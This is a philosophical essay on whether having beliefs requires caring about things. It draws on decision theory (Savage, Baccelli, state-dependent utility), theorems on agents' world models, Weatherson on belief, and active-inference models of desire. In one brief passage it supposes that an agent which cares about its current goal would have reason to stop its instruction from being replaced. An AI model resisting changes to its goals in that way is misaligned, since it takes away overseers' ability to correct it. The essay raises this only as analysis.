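In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires agents to perform well only on average. The agents bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has a probability of 0.8, betting the wrong way cuts the chance of winning by three quarters, from 0.8 to 0.2. An agent that falls only 3 per cent short of the best possible result on such bets therefore bets the wrong way only 4 per cent of the time, so it must have some way of telling likely events from unlikely ones.

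This applies to memory too. Two apple trees may look the same in January even though one had a fungal infection in the autumn. If the right bet is confidently that one tree will do well in spring and confidently that the other won't, an agent whose memory treats the two histories alike must bet badly on at least one of them.

How much an agent must know depends on which bets it faces. Bets at even odds only show whether a probability is above or below 0.5, so an agent could treat 0.6 and 0.9 alike and still bet perfectly. To find the actual probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various chances of winning. If none of the bets depends on the colour of a star, the theorem doesn't require the agent to keep track of it.

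These results show that an agent's behaviour contains information about the environment, but not that the agent contains a separate map that it consults. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what it knows. A belief is a state that represents how the world is, so moving from "the policy contains this information" to "the agent believes it" requires a further inference. That inference is plausible, because something inside the agent must produce the behaviour, but the theorems don't prove it.

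### One goal in one environment

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out exactly how much a simple kind of agent must know if it has a single goal and its environment never changes. The agent always knows which state it is in, has no memory, never acts at random and collects as much reward as possible. An observer initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities for the environment as equally likely.

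An environment with 10 states and 4 actions takes 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 independent probabilities to describe fully. A policy picks one action in each state, so there are 4¹⁰ policies, or a little over a million. Harwood and colleagues prove that each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. If we swap the effects of two actions in one state, the best policy for the new environment is the old one with those two actions swapped in that state, so no policy can have a larger share than another. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the environment down to about a millionth of the possibilities, which is 20 bits of information. With n states and m actions, it gives n log₂ m bits.

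Twenty bits is very little information about 360 probabilities, each of which could take infinitely many values. So an agent with one goal in one setting can act perfectly while its behaviour reveals only roughly what its world is like.

The answer is also the same for every reward function, as long as at least two states have different rewards. An agent that gets a reward in only one state reveals just as much as an agent with a different reward in each of the ten. By this measure, an agent that cares about more things doesn't need to know more.

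That conclusion depends partly on the environments assumed. In almost all of them, every state has some chance of leading to every other, so a wrong action anywhere affects the reward. Real orchards contain plenty of things that have no noticeable effect on any particular tree. An agent that cares about only one tree could ignore those things, even though an agent that cares about everything in the orchard could not.

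### Models that leave things out

Some AI researchers design models to ignore whatever doesn't matter to the task. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. The programs calculate the value of each state with a formula like Koller and Parr's. Two models are "value equivalent" if they give the same results in these calculations for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign values to states.

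Suppose the keeper's calculations depend on soil moisture but not on beetles. A model that correctly predicts the moisture but wrongly predicts that every beetle has spots is then value equivalent to the truth, because it still leads the keeper to the right decisions about the tree.

The more policies and value functions a model has to be useful for, the less it can get wrong, so fewer models pass. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, transition models can differ in 360 independent ways. Under Grimm and colleagues' formula, four suitably independent policies and five independent value functions leave at most 200. With ten value functions instead of five, only the true model is left.

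Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Proper Value Equivalence*, a 2021 follow-up, notes that models learned this way can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity because they don't use it on irrelevant details. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that needs to know whether a drawer will open. The robot can forget the drawer's texture, but it has to keep track of whether there might be a latch.

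Memory can leave things out in the same way. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to work out from experience which of several environments they are in. They prove that an agent's memory must distinguish two environments that require incompatible actions in the same situation. If the same actions work well in both, the agent may not need to tell them apart, however different they are in other respects.

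An agent can care about little and learn about little. A keeper who spent her life in one greenhouse, following a routine that always worked, could be excellent at her job and know almost nothing about anything else.

Other systems learn to predict whatever they observe, whether or not it is useful. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* contrasts two views about where good world models come from. One view is that an agent gets a good model as a by-product of learning to maximise reward. The other is that reward preserves only what the agent needs to act, so a faithful model has to come from learning to predict the stream of observations. The theorems suggest that the first view is most plausible when the rewards come from many tasks or many environments, and least plausible when they come from only one.

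Language models are the best-known case of learning by prediction. In the first stage of training, they learn to predict text, and since people write about stars, cider and beetles, the models learn something about all of them. Every error counts against a model, but this doesn't mean it cares about everything it predicts, because the training favours accurate predictions rather than particular outcomes. A correct prediction that a story's apple tree dies scores just as well as an equally confident and correct prediction that it lives. Later training may well give a language model preferences of its own, but the breadth of its knowledge isn't evidence that it has them.

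### Being able to pursue a goal and having it

The 2025 theorem could be used to argue against the idea that agents have beliefs about more things than they care about. It links a broad world model to competence at a broad range of goals. If being able to pursue a goal amounted to caring about it, an agent with many beliefs would also care about many things.

But the agents that Richens and colleagues describe can pursue opposite goals. The same policy can follow the instruction "keep the tree alive" or "kill the tree", and it needs much the same knowledge for both. No utility function can rank a world with a living tree both above and below an otherwise identical world with a dead one, so the agent can't care about both goals even though it can pursue either. Similarly, a taxi driver who knows every street in a city can take you to any address in it, but wants to go to few of them.

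Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem also undermines the supposed link between what an agent models and what it cares about. The agent in the theorem learns a broad model to serve a single utility function. Anyone who has that model can use it to find good decisions for any other utility function over the same variables, including ones the original agent would oppose.

It is less clear what an agent values while it is carrying out an instruction. The surface-account identifies valuing with dispositions to act, feel and deliberate. On this account, an agent that goes to great lengths to protect a tree has at least some of what it takes to value it, though perhaps only until the next instruction arrives. Alternatively, the agent might have a single lasting care, which is to do whatever it has been told. The difference affects what the agent has reason to do if it can influence its instructions.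 An agent that cares about the tree, even temporarily, has a reason to stop anyone from replacing "keep the tree alive" with "kill the tree", whereas an agent that cares only about following instructions would be just as content to follow the new one. The 2025 theorem can't settle which description is right, because it assumes that goals come from outside and that the agent has no say in them. Under either description, the agent lacks a separate, lasting care for each of the goals it could pursue.

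Beliefs and goals do remain tied together in one respect. Richens and colleagues point out that planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method works out the world model from a policy and its goals. Similarly, the observer who deduced the keeper's 0.3 from her spraying had to know her utilities first. If she had cared about nothing, she would have had no reason to spray at one value of q and not at another, and the observer could have learned nothing about her beliefs from her actions.

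## Does having a belief require caring about something?

The keeper's spraying revealed her beliefs only because she cared about the outcome. Baccelli (2015) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that an agent who is indifferent between all its options could have any beliefs.

The strongest formal tie between belief and care comes from Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s, who both inferred degrees of belief from preferences between bets. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a prize if the summer is wet and winning it with a 0.5 chance in a lottery. Then their probability for a wet summer is 0.5. If they would rather win the prize if the summer is wet than if there is a late frost, they think a wet summer is more likely. The method works only if the person wants the prize, so one of Savage's axioms requires the agent to prefer some outcome to another. If a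 degree of belief is nothing more than a pattern in such preferences, an agent who cares about nothing has no beliefs.

### When nothing would matter

An observer can't always infer an agent's beliefs from her bets, even if she cares about something. Baccelli imagines a political expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win an election, but who thinks the victory would be such a disaster that no payoff could matter to her afterwards. She won't bet any money on the candidate, so an observer who infers her beliefs from her bets will get them badly wrong.

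Savage calls an event "null" for an agent if changing only what she would get in that event never changes her preferences. He gives every null event a probability of zero. But an event can be null for her either because she is certain it won't happen or because she wouldn't care what she got if it did. Baccelli calls the first kind "cognitively null" and the second "conatively null", and shows that both produce the same preferences.

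The keeper has this problem with her own tree. She thinks it has a 0.25 chance of dying. Money is useful to her only for protecting the tree, so money she would receive if it died is worth nothing to her. She therefore turns down every bet that pays out on its death, just as she would if she were certain it would live. The only prize she would want is a living tree, which nobody can give her once the tree is dead. As a result, we can't infer from her bets how likely she thinks the tree is to die, even though the tree is what she cares about most.

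### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

As before, the keeper thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely, and gives the tree a 0.9 chance of surviving a wet one and a 0.6 chance of surviving a dry one. A nursery offers two kinds of ticket for a treatment that makes survival certain, one valid only if the summer is wet and the other only if it is dry. The treatment adds 0.1 to her utility in a wet summer and 0.4 in a dry one.

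Her brother grows apples too. He thinks the chance of a dry summer is 0.8, and the treatment would add 0.25 to his utility whatever the weather.

| | Wet summer | Dry summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeper's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the treatment adds for her | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Value of the ticket to her | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Brother's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| What the treatment adds for him | 0.25 | 0.25 |
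| Value of the ticket to him | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The keeper and the brother agree on the value of every ticket. An observer who assumed the treatment was worth the same in both kinds of summer would be right about the brother but wrong about the keeper.

We can build such a pair for any agent. Let p(s) be her probability for state s, and u(s, x) the utility of getting x in that state. Choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and replace u(s, x) with

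p(s) × u(s, x) ÷ q(s)

When we calculate expected utility with the new utilities, u(s, x) × p(s)/q(s), the q(s) cancels and leaves the original p(s) × u(s, x). With p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.2, 0.8), the keeper's utilities are multiplied by 2.5 in a wet summer and by 0.625 in a dry one, so 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0.25. Every choice stays the same. If utility can depend on the state, choices determine only the product of probability and utility. Baccelli concludes that the only safe inference from choices to beliefs is that the agent gives any non-null event a probability above zero.

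A defender of Savage could answer that we have described the outcomes badly. The keeper cares whether the tree lives, not about the treatment itself, and a living tree has a utility of 1 in any weather. On this description, her utilities no longer depend on the summer, and her probabilities come out as 0.5 and 0.5. This is right about the keeper, but the observer has to know already that she cares only about the tree, and can't learn that from the tickets.

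In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the trouble remains even when some prize appears to have a constant value. Their example involves two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. A simpler version uses crates of apples that sell for $20 in a dry summer and $10 in a wet one. Someone who would pay the same for $1 if the summer is dry as for $1 if it is wet seems to think the two equally likely. But she would pay twice as much for a crate if the summer is dry as for a crate if it is wet. If we treat the crate as the constant prize, she seems to think a dry summer is twice as likely as a wet one.

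Sometimes the agent's preferences reveal the problem. In Baccelli's main example, Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that he thinks is equally likely to cure or kill her. In one version, her death would make him more cautious about money, so that his utility for an amount x would be √x instead of x. With a prize of 100, he would rather bet on a one-in-ten event that can happen only if she lives than on her death, but with a prize of 9 his preference reverses. Savage's axioms rule out such reversals. But if her death would instead halve the value of every sum to him, his preferences satisfy all the axioms, and Savage's method puts her chance of survival at two-thirds, although he believes it is one-half.

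The economist Robert Aumann put the case of the sick wife to Savage in a letter. Savage admitted that it was a serious difficulty, but chose to put up with it for lack of a better method. That choice is reasonable for some purposes. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) describes a woman whose husband has been left paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome. She would pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays out $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she gives his recovery a probability of 0.9. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, the probability is about 0.82. Both descriptions predict the same insurance purchases, but they could give different predictions about whether she would book a holiday for next summer.

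### Getting the belief back

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, look for the missing information in hypothetical preferences. Their theory asks what the agent would prefer if the states had some stipulated probabilities, and requires those preferences to be consistent with her actual ones. If the keeper and her brother imagined that wet and dry summers were equally likely, she would still value a dry-summer ticket four times as much as a wet-summer one, because the treatment does four times as much good in a dry summer. He would value the two tickets equally. Dividing the ratios in their actual preferences by these hypothetical ratios gives their beliefs. She thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely, and he thinks a dry summer is four times as likely as a wet one.

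*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 theory doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the theorist picks the stipulated probabilities arbitrarily. The paper develops a different system, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises Karni and Schmeidler's result. The agent has to rank both ordinary acts and lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as a 0.3 chance of "dry summer, with treatment". The two rankings have to agree within any one state.

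Nobody can actually give the keeper a lottery over summers. Baccelli argues that every complete solution relies on options that nobody can actually offer, and that preferences must include more than choices if they are to reveal beliefs. This is awkward for economists who want to define belief by what people choose, but not for anyone who thinks that beliefs exist whether or not choices reveal them and that bets are one way to measure them.

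Tsakas uses ordinary bets, but on something else. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial in which he has a 0.5 chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got, so she has no stake in that question to distort her bets. These bets show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 0.8 if he recovered and 0.4 if he didn't. Let r be her probability that he recovers. Then

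0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.25. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Since he has a 0.5 chance of getting the placebo, her probability that he would recover without the drug is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1.

Tsakas compares this to using instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. It is easier to believe that the wife is indifferent to the drug than that she is indifferent to her husband's health, although her choices can't prove either. The method also requires her to want money at least a little, whether or not he stays paralysed. If nothing would matter to her if he stayed paralysed, no bet could reveal the 0.4. So the proxy works when utilities are rescaled, but not when an event is conatively null.

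### One prize for every question?

A natural reply is that belief may require caring about something, but caring about one suitable prize is enough. The keeper doesn't care about the colour of a star, yet we can find out what she believes about it by offering her bets with the tree's survival as the prize. This works whenever the prize adds the same amount of utility whatever the answer turns out to be, even if she also cares about the answer. Tsakas notes that adding a fixed amount to all the utilities in one state doesn't change the inferred belief, so a football fan who longs for her team to win can reveal her real opinion of its chances when the prize is a bar of chocolate, provided she would enjoy it equally after a win or a defeat.

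Finding one prize that meets this condition for every question is harder. Matolcsi (2026) tries several in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. Money fails for a question about hyperinflation, because ten dollars would be worth little if it happened. Chocolate fails in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers toss a coin and wake her once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, using a drug to make her forget the first of the two wakings. Each time she wakes, she chooses between a bet that gives her chocolate if the coin landed heads and one that gives her chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, she should be indifferent when p is 1/3. If they are no better than one, she should be indifferent when p is about 0.38. So her "probability" of heads depends on how much she values a repeated experience.

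Matolcsi's best candidate is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, where nothing on Earth can affect it. This works for questions about rain and hyperinflation. It fails for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because we would have to decide whether the planet appeared inside the simulation or outside it. Matolcsi keeps probabilities for ordinary questions but gives them up for questions like this.

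The tree is the only thing the keeper cares about for its own sake. A prize that benefits the tree works well for testing her beliefs about stars, but it is useless for testing whether she believes the tree will live. The method therefore works best on beliefs about things that don't affect what she cares about, which makes it a poor basis for arguing that she must care about whatever she has beliefs about.

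### Why preferences divide at all

If choices alone don't separate beliefs from values, it is reasonable to ask why people separate them, as the computer engineer Wei Dai does in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*. People tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong and that values can't, or at least not to the same degree. Dai's example is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones while treating their values with much more respect. The choice of what to replace is arbitrary if the line between beliefs and values is arbitrary.

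Dai divides the puzzle into two questions. The first is why preferences have the structure of expected utility, and in particular why they roughly satisfy "independence", the condition that what you prefer to happen in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. The second is why we represent that structure with a probability function and a utility function, when Vladimir Nesov had shown that two probability functions would also work.

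Nesov's construction fits Jeffrey's framework. Once the utilities are rescaled so that none is negative and their probability-weighted average is 1, multiplying the probability P of each world by its utility gives values that add up to 1. These values form a second probability function, Q, and the desirability of any proposition A is Q(A) ÷ P(A). Samet and Schmeidler (2019) note that Bolker's axioms had already guaranteed that preferences can be represented by a ratio of two measures.

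For the keeper, who gives a living tree utility 1 and a dead one 0, Q has a simple meaning. It consists of the probabilities she would have if she were certain that the tree would survive. We can also blend the two functions. Let P′ be 0.8P + 0.2Q, and let Q′ be 0.2P + 0.8Q:

| Proposition | P | Q | Q ÷ P | P′ | Q′ | Q′ ÷ P′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tree survives | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
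| Rainfall is high | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| The star is blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rainfall is low | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

The ranking is the same in both versions. If we read P′ as her beliefs, she is slightly more optimistic about the tree and has slightly less at stake in it. We can't tell from her preferences which version is correct.

The star's row stays the same under any blend of P and Q, because the two give equal probabilities to any proposition the keeper is exactly indifferent to. In Jeffrey's framework, then, the ambiguity affects only her beliefs about things that matter to her. It affects more of her beliefs in Savage's framework, where she chooses between acts and never says which states she would be glad to hear about.

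The choice between representations also affects how we describe learning. If the keeper learns that rainfall will be high, P changes but her utility function doesn't. Q also changes, because it now gives high rainfall a probability of 1, so someone who called Q her "values" would say that the weather forecast had changed her values. The claim that values can stay the same while knowledge grows is about utility functions. Within Savage's framework, it holds under any rescaling, because evidence that only rules out some states leaves the rescaled utilities usable without changes.

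Dai tentatively suggests two reasons for the usual division. The first is that it saves work, because an agent with two probability functions has to update both on every piece of evidence, while an agent with one probability function and one utility function updates only the first. The second is that it helps people share what they know. If two people start from the same probabilities and differ only in their utilities, one can tell the other that a dry summer has a 0.8 chance. Otherwise, she would have to pass on all her raw observations for the other to reinterpret. This second reason applies to creatures that depend on talking to each other, but not to a solitary agent. Dai also mentions that the division could be an accident of human evolution, without claiming that this is likely.

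### Probability as a degree of caring

A more radical idea is that probabilities are themselves a kind of care. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four accounts of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real they are.
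- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Every account has trouble explaining where the weights come from. Before an agent has observed anything, its weights should reflect total ignorance, but any set of weights seems to contain some information. Dai leans towards the fourth account because arbitrary values are easier to accept than arbitrary beliefs.

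One commenter objects that this would allow wishful thinking, because if no set of weights is correct, people could choose to care only about the worlds where everything goes well. Dai answers that people don't care only about those worlds and can't decide to, any more than they can make themselves happy by assigning infinite utility to everything. He asks whether the commenter would spend all his money on lottery tickets if he saw conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real. If not, perhaps he already cares more about simple, orderly worlds. The commenter calls this a good point but is still inclined to think that his memories, in which wishing has never made anything happen, are evidence about which world is real.

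On the fourth account, the keeper cares at least a little about every world to which she gives any weight, so having beliefs does require caring. But she need not care about everything she has beliefs about. If she gives more weight to worlds where the star is blue, she cares more about what happens to the tree in those worlds. She need not want the star to be blue, because a living tree can have the same utility whatever the star's colour. The account also assumes that all possible worlds are real, which goes well beyond the many branches of quantum mechanics. Someone who rejects that assumption has much less reason to treat probability as care.

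### Beliefs and interests

People also believe things outright, without assigning them a probability. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, holds that to believe something in this sense is to be willing to use it as a starting point in deliberation. One main condition is that there is some possible decision in which you would take it for granted. The other is that, for any question you are currently interested in, your answer and your reasons for it are the same as they would be if you were told to assume the belief was true.

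Weatherson describes a character, Erwin, who is asked how many full centuries have passed since the Battle of Agincourt. Erwin takes it for granted that the battle was in 1415 and answers six. Then someone offers him a bet that will be good for everyone if the date is right and will condemn all of humanity if it is wrong. Erwin sensibly declines. Weatherson says that when Erwin declines, he doesn't believe the battle was in 1415 but only thinks it very probable. Erwin's evidence hasn't changed, but he is now interested in a question for which the small chance of error matters.

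Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder object that a fully rational person wouldn't lose a belief just because the stakes changed. Their example is Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam but wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. She still seems to believe it. Weatherson replies that if she does, she must also believe that by taking the bet she would win a penny and lose nothing. She wants the penny, so refusing the bet would make no sense. This reply is strong if believing something means taking it for granted. It is weaker against someone who thinks a belief can be a standing habit that Stella overrides in dangerous situations, which is roughly Ross and Schroeder's own view.

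Either way, this connection differs from the one that would threaten the argument's second step. Erwin's concern for humanity affects whether he believes the date, but believing it never made him care when the battle was. The interests in Weatherson's theory also include curiosity, like that of the dog walker who wondered about a neighbour's umbrella but had no preference about the answer. Weatherson adds that someone relaxing by a stream, without a care in the world, still believes that the battle was in 1415. The first condition does seem to require some caring, since taking something for granted in a decision means treating one option as better than another because of it, and an agent that could never prefer anything could hardly do that.

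### Looking inside

Weatherson once identified beliefs by the results of deliberation and now thinks this was a mistake, because two people can reach the same choice through different reasoning. Sully and Mack are baseball fans who can each choose between two bets. The first pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year, and the second pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins it this year. Sully takes it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, sees that the second bet can't do worse, and takes it. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and also takes the second bet. Only Sully treats the date as settled in his reasoning.

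The same goes for the keeper and her brother. Suppose two machines value the nursery's tickets just as they do. An engineer opens one and finds 0.5 stored for a dry summer. The machine raises this number when a barometer points to "dry" and also uses it to predict soil moisture. It stores the benefit of the treatment separately. The other machine has 0.8 in the same place. The engineer now has good reason to say that the machines have different beliefs, although no sale of tickets could have shown it. She could use the same method to find beliefs in a machine that cared about nothing, such as a forecasting program that represents tomorrow's weather but has no preferences about it. That program has beliefs if a belief is a state that represents how the world is. Someone who agrees with Ramsey that beliefs are maps by which we steer could deny this, because the program doesn't use its forecasts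 to pursue any goal.

But a machine might not contain separate numbers for beliefs and values. A commenter on Dai's question about beliefs and values describes a dog that barks, is poked with a hot poker and barks less afterwards. The dog may now believe that barking leads to pain. Or the poke may only have weakened the connections in its brain that lead to barking, in which case it is unclear whether a belief or a value changed.

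A third ticket machine could store only the products, 0.05 for a wet-summer ticket and 0.20 for a dry-summer one. It could still learn from the keeper's barometer, which points to "dry" before 80 per cent of dry summers and 20 per cent of wet ones. When the needle points to "dry", the machine multiplies 0.20 by 0.8 and 0.05 by 0.2, and now values the dry-summer ticket 16 times as much as the other. A machine that kept probabilities and utilities apart would reach the same ratio. But with a hundred kinds of prize, the third machine would have to correct a hundred products for each kind of summer, while the others would correct one probability. Because it stores only products, it also couldn't report how likely a dry summer was.

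## Are beliefs and values separate parts of a mind?

If human minds work like the ticket machine that stores only products, then the statement "her beliefs changed and her values didn't" may not describe anything in anyone's head.

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit, meaning which side should change when mind and world don't match. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) explain that an agent benefits from changing its beliefs to fit the world, and from the world coming to fit its desires. Suppose the orchard keeper believes that the soil is moist and also wants it to be moist. If she digs and finds it dry, she should give up the belief but keep the desire and water the soil.

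### A spring and a thermostat

Some systems don't have separate beliefs and values. A commenter on Dai's question about beliefs and values considered a very simple stable system, a weight on a damped spring. If you pull the weight down and let go, it returns to rest. The force in the spring carries information about how far the weight is from its resting place, so it would be the spring's "belief". The same force moves the weight back, so it would also be the spring's "value".

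The force equals the spring's stiffness times the distance, so a spring twice as stiff pulls twice as hard from the same distance. We could describe the stiffer spring as believing that the weight is twice as far away, or as caring twice as much about getting it back, and nothing in the spring makes one description more accurate than the other.

Two states are separate if something can change either one without changing the other. A thermostat's temperature reading and dial setting pass this test. The heater responds to the gap between them, but holding ice against the thermometer changes only the reading, and turning the dial changes only the setting. The test is useful even if a thermostat has no beliefs in any rich sense.

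Keeping beliefs and values separate is most useful to an agent that plans, because the agent can then use the same beliefs to pursue different goals. Someone can use the same map of an orchard to reach the well or to avoid it, whereas arrows painted on the ground lead to one place and have to be repainted for every new destination.

### One kind of thing?

In her dialogue with Mateusz Bagiński, *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, Nora Ammann doubts that real minds contain beliefs and values as two sorts of object, though people talk as if they did. In her picture there is only the agent's structure, including its body, which produces actions when it meets the environment. "Belief" and "value" describe the relation between the agent's structure and the environment's, and the direction of fit determines how belief-like or value-like that relation is. She therefore thinks that every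 belief update is also a value update, though sometimes one too small to show. She compares these small updates to learning something that doesn't immediately change what you do.

If the keeper learns something about beetles but acts no differently, a suitable bet can still reveal her new belief. A hidden change in her values should likewise show up in some choice. We could ask her, before and after a lecture on Andromeda, how much comfort she would give up to turn a certainly dead tree into a certainly living one. The outcomes are certain and fully described, so her beliefs about the odds can't affect her answer. If the lecture changed her values, her answer to some question of this kind should change.

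Learning a fact might change what an agent cares about, because the same connections in a brain may help to store many things, and learning one could slightly disturb others. But that disturbance would have little to do with what the fact was about. A lecture on the capital of Mongolia might shift an agent's care for a tree just as much as a lecture on the tree itself. The motivating belief objection claims instead that certain truths move an agent because of what they are about.

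Ammann also needs the stronger claim that beliefs and values are stored in the same place, as they are in the spring example, not just that they are the same type of thing. A spreadsheet can hold a price and a quantity in the same type of cell, and you can still change the price without changing the quantity.

Bagiński agrees that beliefs and values are two aspects of one kind of thing, but he expects the distinction to remain meaningful in less detailed descriptions of a mind. He wants to separate two kinds of change. In one, an agent learns that something it wanted is out of reach or that a promising action won't work. In the other, new understanding makes the agent rethink the values themselves. Its values then change more than its beliefs do, and the change in beliefs doesn't cause the change in values. The keeper's soil test led to a change of the first kind. Visiting the flooded town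 may have led to one of the second, since it added almost nothing to the facts in the report. Describing that difference requires two words, even if beliefs and values are the same kind of thing in the brain. Ammann's claim that real agents can't choose to keep their values fixed doesn't depend on whether we use one word or two.

### Goals as predictions

Predictive processing theories in neuroscience are a much more detailed attempt to do without the division between beliefs and values. They hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. It can revise a prediction to match the world, or it can act to make the prediction come true, which theorists call active inference. On this account, a hungry rat presses a lever for food because it predicts that it won't be hungry.

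In *Beyond desire?*, the philosopher Andy Clark describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs". Yon and colleagues quote Clark and two co-authors as writing "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, the value of an outcome corresponds to the logarithm of its prior probability, so an agent prefers the outcomes it expects in advance.

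Critics reply with the dark-room problem. An agent that only wanted its predictions to come true could shut itself in a dark, silent room, predict darkness and silence, and never be wrong. Defenders answer that living things make optimistic predictions that they won't revise, such as a full stomach and a body temperature of about 37°C. When the agent in the room gets hungry, its prediction of a full stomach becomes false, and it has to go out and eat to make it true.

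But a prediction that resists the evidence strongly enough to drive action is likely to be inaccurate as a belief. In these theories, the brain combines its prediction with the evidence of its senses and gives more weight to whichever it takes to be more precise. Suppose your hand is 30 centimetres from a mug and you predict that it is at the mug. With equal weights, you would estimate that your hand was 15 centimetres from the mug. If the prediction had nine times the weight of the evidence, you would estimate 3 centimetres, although your hand hadn't moved. Yon and colleagues point out that more weight for the prediction necessarily means less for the evidence, so one state can't be both a desire and an accurate belief. Yet people who reach for a mug keep track of their hands and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues also mention addiction, in which a person can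 expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

In 2015 the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues introduced models of a different design. The agent compares plans by their "expected free energy", which *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) defines in a form equivalent to this:

G(π) = −E[ D( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) ] − E[ ln p_C(o) ]

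Here π is a plan, s stands for the hidden states of the world, and o for the observations the plan would lead to. The agent's beliefs about the hidden states are q(s | π) before it makes those observations and q(s | o, π) afterwards. D measures how far apart the two are, so the first part of the formula is the amount the agent expects to learn. The distribution p_C gives high probabilities to observations the agent prefers, so −ln p_C(o) is small for those and large for unwelcome ones. E averages over the observations the agent predicts. The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to e^(−G), so it favours plans with a low G.

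Suppose this agent is in the dark room, and p_C gives 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. If the agent stays, it will certainly be hungry and learn nothing. If it leaves, there is a 0.5 chance of food outside. It will also learn whether there is any, and that information is worth ln 2, or about 0.69.

- Staying: −0 − ln 0.1 = 2.30
- Leaving: −0.69 − (0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 0.1) = 0.51

So the agent leaves with a probability of about 0.86. If it then learns that there is no food outside, both plans score 2.30, and it expects to be hungry whichever it chooses. It still prefers to be fed, because p_C gives that a probability of 0.9.

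Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that these models once again separate beliefs from desires. Their example is an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue. It stores what it has learned about the world in two tables, A and B, and its preferred outcomes in a third, C, so it can learn to expect blue while still preferring red. They call such an agent "Humean", after David Hume, because it needs both a belief and a desire to act. They add that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, whether it represents how the world is or how the agent wants it to be. Calling the agent's preferences, p_C, a "prior belief" therefore doesn't make them a belief about how the world is.

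The arithmetic supports them, because apart from the information term, minimising G is the same as maximising expected utility, with ln p_C(o) as the utility of an observation. Writing the preferences as a probability distribution changes the notation, as Nesov's second probability function did, but the agent still has two sets of numbers that can change independently.

Theorists who use active inference models disagree about how to describe them. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) explicitly separates the preference distribution from the agent's model of the world, and *Active Inference* (2026) treats preferences as what the agent wants and beliefs as what it takes to be the case. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, try to remove the apparent conflict between the models and everyday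 talk of desires. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, thinks the division is unnecessary and defines desire as a chain of inferences that starts from the agent's own emotional state. Even if a brain infers what it wants this way, it can want something other than what it expects to get.

Some of the stronger statements rest on a broader idea, the free energy principle. According to this principle, any system that keeps itself in existence will behave as if it were modelling and predicting its surroundings. Some of its supporters infer that goals and desires don't really exist. Junker and colleagues reply that this follows only on one reading of the principle. On another reading, we can redescribe such systems as minimising free energy, but this leaves open what mechanisms they contain, and those in an oil drop and a human being could be very different.

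The information term does make the agent seek information for its own sake, whereas the keeper would pay for a test only if the result might change what she did. If the agent is unsure of a star's colour, a plan that reveals the colour scores better, so the agent has a reason to look. Its uncertainty still gives it no reason to hope for blue, because p_C can assign the same probability to seeing each colour.

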